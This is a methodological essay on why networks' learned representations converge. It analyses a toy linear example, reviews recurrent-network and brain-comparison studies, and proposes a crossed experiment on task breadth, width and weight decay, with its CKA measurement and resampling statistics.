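An experiment that changes one factor at a time can miss a cause that works only in combination with another. Adding a second task can't change what a network represents if the hidden layer is too small to accommodate it. Widening the layer doesn't make two networks alike if nothing determines how they use the extra units. If an experimenter starts with small, narrowly trained, unregularized networks and adds tasks, width and regularization in three separate experiments, each change might have little effect, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that none of the three matters.

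### An example with two inputs

A toy linear example illustrates how this can happen. The input $x = (x_1, x_2)$ is either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. Networks A and B each compute $\hat y = W_2W_1x$ and have no task in common. A learns to output $x_1$, or both $x_1$ and $x_2$. B learns to output $x_1+x_2$, or both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. The hidden layer has one or two units. Training finds either the best fit with the smallest weight norm or any best fit, regardless of norm.

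With these inputs the kernel is $K = W_1^{\mathsf T}W_1$, and the similarity $s$ is the cosine between two kernels, which is CKA without centring.

Centring would make the score useless here. With only two inputs, every centred kernel is a multiple of the same matrix, so any two networks that distinguish the inputs would have a CKA of 1.

With one task and the smallest norm, A's hidden layer represents only $x_1$ and B's only $x_1+x_2$. Apart from scale, the kernels and their similarity are

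$$K_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad s=\frac{1}{1\times 2}=0.5.$$

A second hidden unit changes nothing, because the smallest-norm solution still uses only one direction.

With two tasks and one hidden unit, neither network can produce both of its outputs, because each can represent only one direction of the input. In both networks, every direction fits equally well. If the angle between A's direction and B's is $\theta$, the similarity is $\cos^2\theta$, which averages 0.5 when the directions are random.

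With two tasks, two units and the smallest norm, $K_A$ is the identity matrix $I$ and $K_B$ is $\sqrt2\,I$. They differ only in scale, so the similarity is 1.

If the norm is free, A can multiply $x_2$ by five in its first layer and divide it by five in its second, while B does the same with $x_1$. Both networks still give the right answers, but now

$$K_A=\mathrm{diag}(1,25),\qquad K_B=\mathrm{diag}(25,1),\qquad s=\frac{25+25}{1+625}\approx 0.08.$$

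The networks could just as well have identical kernels, so the tasks don't fix the score.

To fill in the remaining cases, we have to assume which solution training reaches when the norm is free. If the first-layer weights of a two-unit network are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the second layer then fits the tasks exactly, the average similarity is $(\pi/4)^2$, or about 0.62. This average is the same for one task as for two, because almost any pair of random units carries enough information for both tasks.

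| Tasks per network | Hidden units | Norm free | Norm minimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 (average) | 0.5 (average) |
| 1 | 2 | 0.62 (average, under the assumption) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.62 (average, under the assumption) | 1 |

The baseline has one task, one unit and a free norm. Adding a second task alone or minimizing the norm alone has no effect on similarity, and adding a second unit alone raises it only to 0.62. Changing any two of these together raises similarity no higher than 0.62, but changing all three raises it to 1.

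If an experimenter started at the other end, with two tasks, two units and the smallest norm, each factor would instead seem very important, because undoing any one change lowers similarity from 1 to 0.62 or less. Two careful studies of the same networks could therefore disagree just because they started from different settings.

The example shows that the three causes can depend on one another, but not that they do in deep networks. It assumes the result of training instead of simulating it, and its tasks were chosen for convenience to be perpendicular and equally strong. If B's second output were half as strong, the highest score would be 0.95 instead of 1. Deep networks are also nonlinear and usually have far more units than their tasks need. With that many units, the condition on width might always hold and so go unnoticed.

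### Where the explanations conflict

The table below lists what each explanation predicts if it acts alone. "Raw" scores are scores before calibration.

| Intervention | Task breadth | Model size | Simplicity bias | Measurement | Where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More independent tasks, disjoint pairs | Rises, then levels off | No change | No change | Little change | Breadth against the rest |
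| Redundant tasks under new names | No change | No change | No change | Little change | Nowhere; a rise would point to the extra data |
| Greater width, all tasks learned | No change | Rises, then levels off | Rises if the bias strengthens with width | Only raw scores rise | Breadth against size; size against measurement |
| Greater width, strength of bias held constant | No change | Rises, then levels off | No change | Only raw scores rise | Size against the rest |
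| Different regularizers, same outputs | No change | No change | Networks with the same regularizer are more alike | Raw scores shift if the rank changes | Bias against the rest |
| Calibration and an untrained baseline | Trend remains | Trend remains | Trend remains | Trend shrinks or disappears | Measurement against the rest |
| More tasks, width and regularization together | Rises | Rises | Rises | Raw scores rise | Nowhere |

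Surveys of existing models correspond roughly to the last row. The other rows separate the explanations, but a single result showing no change in similarity in one of them is weak evidence. In the two-input example, adding tasks raises similarity in only one of the four combinations of width and norm, so an experimenter has to repeat each intervention at several settings of the other factors.

### A study of 3,400 recurrent networks

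The closest study varies all three kinds of factor, but separately. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks from neuroscience. The networks had to remember the last signal on each of several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, generate sine waves, or track a position from speed and direction. The study used 68 settings with 50 seeds each. Of these settings, 15 varied task complexity, 15 varied the strength of feature learning, 12 varied width and 26 varied regularization.

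Huang, Singh and colleagues measured how much the networks in each setting differed in behaviour, dynamics and weights. For behaviour, they tested the networks on trials or delays twice as long as in training and measured the spread of their errors. For dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule that predicts its next state from recent ones, then compared the rules after rotating them to match as closely as possible. For weights, they compared the recurrent connections after reordering the units to get the closest match.

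| Factor increased | Behaviour | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Feature learning | Less alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Width | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Low-rank or sparsity penalty | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The dynamics column's apparent support for all three causes applies to dynamics, not kernels. Huang, Singh and colleagues also compared representations, using a score based on canonical correlation, and the four factors no longer had consistent effects. They argue that recurrent networks compute through changes in their states over time, so networks with similar dynamics can arrange their states differently. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) had similarly found that the geometry of representations varied considerably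 with architecture and activation function, while the arrangement of fixed points, the states that don't change once a network reaches them, varied much less.

The choice of similarity score may also matter. Canonical correlation ignores how much a representation varies along each retained direction, so it could miss much of a norm penalty's effect on a kernel.

The task manipulation varies difficulty more than breadth. In most of the complexity settings, the researchers added channels that repeat the same task. They also tried a longer delay, and an extra output that reports the size of the difference between two pulses as well as its sign. All the networks in a comparison learned the same tasks, so the study can't test whether networks trained on different tasks converge.

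Huang, Singh and colleagues never crossed the factors, so they couldn't estimate interactions, but two of their results suggest that interactions exist. First, more complex tasks made the networks' features change more during training, so the effect of complexity may partly be an effect of feature learning. Second, the effect of width depended on the parameterization. With μP, wider networks had more similar dynamics on all four tasks. Under the standard parameterization, wider networks had less similar dynamics on the memory task. Feature learning became unstable and collapsed in the widest ones, and the researchers suspect that this loss outweighed the effect of width.

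The researchers could have crossed all four factors without training more networks. Three levels of each factor make 81 combinations. Training ten seeds per combination on each of four tasks would take 3,240 networks, slightly fewer than they trained.

### Vision models compared with brains

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) varied model size, training length and image type. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images, and compared them with recordings of brain activity in people looking at pictures. The main score is the correlation between the measured brain activity and the best linear prediction of it from the model's activations.

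Among four models trained on the same 1.7 billion images, this score rose from 0.096 for the smallest (21 million parameters) to 0.107 for the largest (1.1 billion). Three other models, all the same size, were each trained on 10 million images. The one trained on everyday photographs resembled the brain more than those trained on satellite images or microscope images of cells.

Raugel and colleagues conclude that model size, training length and image type act "independently and interactively". They scored the models throughout training, so training length varied together with each of the other two factors. But they never varied size and image type together. Every model in the size comparison learned from everyday photographs, and every model in the image comparison had 300 million parameters, so we can't tell whether large models benefit more than small ones from everyday photographs. Testing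 all combinations of four sizes and three image types would require 12 models trained on equal amounts of data, and the study has three of them.

The researchers also don't report training any model with more than one random seed. Their significance tests compare scores across the people in the recordings, so they show that the differences between these particular models would probably hold for other people, but not whether they would hold for new training runs. This matters for a gap as small as the one between the two largest models in the size comparison (0.107 against 0.105).

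Two models can predict brain activity equally well from different features, so similarity to a brain does not establish convergence between networks. Larger models may also score higher because the linear prediction has more activations to use. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-imaging studies of language models and describes one, by Lin and colleagues, in which the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed after the researchers controlled for the number of dimensions.

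Task breadth may also be confounded with model size in this literature. Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions. Some of the reviewed studies found that it makes models more brain-like, by an average of 6 per cent in one of them. López-Cardona and colleagues report that another study, which controlled for model size, found no significant benefit.

### A design with 27 cells

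A crossed experiment on convergence between networks is feasible with the city tasks of Park. It could use three levels of each factor:

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per network | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden size | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Weight decay | None | Moderate | Strong |

This gives 27 combinations, or cells. With ten seeds in each, the experiment needs 270 networks.

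Six of Park's seven tasks can be learned alone, so the experimenter can divide those six into two lists of three. One list might contain compass direction, perimeter and distance, and the other angle, triangle area and whether a city lies inside an outline. In each cell, five networks take their tasks from the first list and five from the second, always in the same order. Networks from different lists never share a task.

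The distance task should come last on its list. Its representations are unusual, so putting it first would lower the similarity between networks trained on one task and exaggerate the effect of adding more tasks. Perimeter should go on the same list as distance, because the two tasks are closely related and splitting them could make networks trained on supposedly disjoint tasks more alike.

A single division of the tasks could still be unrepresentative. Six tasks can be divided into two lists of three in nine other ways. Covering all nine would take 54 more networks, one per list at each of the three task levels, all with middle width and middle weight decay.

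Every network should process the same number of rows, drawn from the same number of unique rows, so that adding tasks doesn't add data. The experimenter should use pilot runs to check whether networks with 64 units can learn three tasks with strong weight decay. If they can't, the experimenter should choose a larger minimum width or weaker weight decay.

μP should keep feature learning comparable across widths, but it complicates weight decay. AdamW, a common version of Adam, shrinks each weight at every update by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight-decay setting. Since μP lowers the hidden layers' learning rate as width grows, the same setting would shrink the weights of a 1,024-unit network only a sixteenth as much per update as those of a 64-unit network. "Strong" weight decay would then mean something different at each width and could produce a false interaction. The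 experimenter can avoid this by raising the setting in proportion to width.

The experiment would test only one kind of simplicity, small weights, and another penalty might interact with width differently. The memory task that Qian and Pehlevan studied requires a total activity of at least $\tau/N$, where $\tau$ is the delay and $N$ is the number of units, and a chain of many units can come close to this minimum. Under an activity penalty, unlike a weight penalty, widening the network therefore changes which solution is best.

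The experiment would need a moderate amount of compute. If a row has about 30 characters, the 42 million rows in one of Park's runs contain about 1.3 billion characters. A six-layer transformer with 1,024 units has about 75 million weights, and training takes roughly six operations per weight per character, or $6\times10^{17}$ in total. A GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in about 100 minutes. The 90 widest networks would need about 150 GPU-hours in total, and the other 180 would need much less.

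### What to measure

The main outcome would be null-calibrated CKA between disjoint pairs, computed over all 5,075 cities. Even with that many inputs, chance CKA could reach about 0.17 at width 1,024, compared with 0.01 at width 64. The experimenter should also measure every network before training, which takes almost no compute.

Choosing one layer in advance is better than searching for the best match. Shi and colleagues found that calibrating the best score over all layers can remove or even reverse a trend. For the LLaMA-1 language models, this calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they used the middle or last layer, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. For the city networks, the fifth layer, which Park chose, would be suitable.

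Reporting a nearest-neighbour score and a rank-based score alongside CKA would help, because the causes may affect different aspects of a representation. Shi and colleagues analyse a simple linear autoencoder in which the training procedure determines whether distances between inputs agree across runs. In a second model, learners with different training objectives agree on the order of the distances but not on the distances themselves. Several of these predictions failed when the researchers tested them on networks outside the theorems' assumptions, so it would be unwise to rely on them, but they are still a good reason to report the extra scores.

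The experimenter should also record loss, accuracy on each task and final weight norms. They should first report the total effect of each factor, then separately report its effect among networks with matched competence.

### Forty-five pairs from ten networks

The ten networks in each cell make 45 pairs, of which 25 share no tasks and 20 have the same tasks. The 45 scores are not independent, because each network appears in nine of them.

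A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the score of networks $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = m + u_i + u_j + e_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the cell's true average, $u_i$ is a tendency of network $i$ to score high or low with every partner, and $e_{ij}$ is specific to the pair. If $u$ has variance $\sigma_u^2$ and $e$ has variance $\sigma_e^2$, the variance of the average over all 45 pairs is

$$\frac{4\sigma_u^2}{10} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{45}.$$

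Treating the pairs as independent would instead give a variance of $(2\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2)/45$. If both standard deviations are 0.02, the correct standard error is 0.013 and the naive one is 0.005. The naive analysis would make the evidence look two and a half times as precise as it is. Measuring more pairs of the same networks would not help.

The solution is to resample networks instead of pairs. In each cell, the computer draws five networks with replacement from each list, collects the scores of the pairs they form, and recalculates the averages and effects. The spread of the results over 10,000 repetitions gives a confidence interval. When a draw contains the same network more than once, the computer should leave out the pairs that match the network with itself, because their similarity is always 1. On average, these make up four of the 20 same-task pairs.

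Brain-imaging researchers use this method when they correlate the brain activity of every pair of people who watched the same film. *Reduced synchronized brain activity in schizophrenia during viewing of comedy movies* resamples 29 people rather than the 406 pairs they form. With only five networks per list, the intervals would be about a tenth too narrow, so a second method is a useful check. A mixed-effects model can estimate a separate term for each member of a pair, much like $u_i$ and $u_j$ above. *Inter-subject synchrony as an index of functional specialization in early childhood* uses such a model for 67 participants. *Trait paranoia shapes inter-subject synchrony in brain activity* uses one for the 231 pairs formed by 22 people and cites evidence that the method controls false positives.

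An average can also hide distinct kinds of solution. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained 400 small networks on each of three timing and comparison tasks. Networks with the same settings and similar performance fell into a few types that solved the task differently. If five networks in a cell found one solution and five found another, 20 of the 45 pairs would agree, and the average would describe neither group. The experimenter should therefore plot all the scores and report the share of pairs that exceed a threshold chosen in advance.

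### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of a factor is its effect averaged over all settings of the other two. For task breadth, the experimenter compares the nine cells with one task, the nine with two and the nine with three. Every network contributes to all three main effects, which makes a crossed design efficient.

An interaction means that one factor's effect depends on the level of another. In the two-input example, the main effect of a second task is only 0.125, because it adds 0.5 in one of the four combinations of width and norm and nothing in the other three. The three-way interaction captures this dependence. At the smallest norm, adding a second unit raises the effect of a second task from 0 to 0.5. With the norm free, adding a second unit doesn't change that effect, so the two changes differ by 0.5.

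Ten seeds per cell are enough to detect an interaction of that size, but not a small one. If each cell's average has a standard error of 0.013, the difference between the highest and lowest level of one factor has a standard error of about 0.006. For a three-way interaction calculated from the eight corner cells, the standard error is about 0.04, so the experiment could easily miss an interaction smaller than 0.08. One-task networks may also vary more than the others, which would make small interactions even harder to detect. The experimenter should therefore name the important interactions in advance: tasks with width, tasks with weight decay, and all three together.

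The upper limit of the similarity score can make two causes appear to interact. Suppose more tasks raise similarity $s$ from 0.5 to 0.75 in narrow networks and from 0.8 to 0.9 in wide ones. Tasks seem to matter less in wide networks, but the distance to 1 halves in both cases, so an analysis of $\log(1-s)$ would find no interaction. This is a concern for the city tasks, where CKA was already near its ceiling with two tasks. A claim about interactions is more convincing if it holds for both $s$ and $\log(1-s)$.

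### Results that would count against each cause

The results would count against task breadth as a cause of convergence if disjoint pairs were no more alike with three tasks than with one at every combination of width and weight decay, provided that the networks had learned their tasks and the similarity scores had room to rise. If similarity rose only in same-task pairs, that would support the argument about shrinking solution sets but count against the Platonic part of the hypothesis.

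If calibrated similarity stayed flat as width increased, or rose no more than it does in untrained networks, that would be evidence against model size as a cause of convergence. The experimenter should repeat the comparison for pairs of networks with different widths, and at equal loss.

Simplicity bias would be a less likely cause of convergence if weight decay had no effect and networks with the same weight decay were no more alike than networks with different amounts. Implicit biases could still be a cause. If weight decay does have an effect, a follow-up should check that the effect persists when the networks' outputs match.

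A further experiment could separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of biases in training. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalizes each new one if the activity of earlier networks can linearly predict its own. The resulting networks solve the same tasks with different representational geometry, and sometimes do better under difficult, unfamiliar conditions. An experimenter could apply this penalty to the widest city networks with three tasks. If the new networks were just as accurate but had very different kernels, three tasks and ample width would not be enough to make representations converge, and the high similarity between networks trained from different seeds without the penalty would have to come from a bias in training. Failing to find such networks would favour task breadth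 as the cause, though less decisively, because the search might have missed them.

Measurement artifacts would not explain a trend that survived calibration and clearly exceeded the change in untrained networks. If similarity rose only in the cells that combine several tasks, a wide hidden layer and strong weight decay, each cause would be necessary in that experiment but none would be sufficient, so the increase could not be divided into separate contributions from each.
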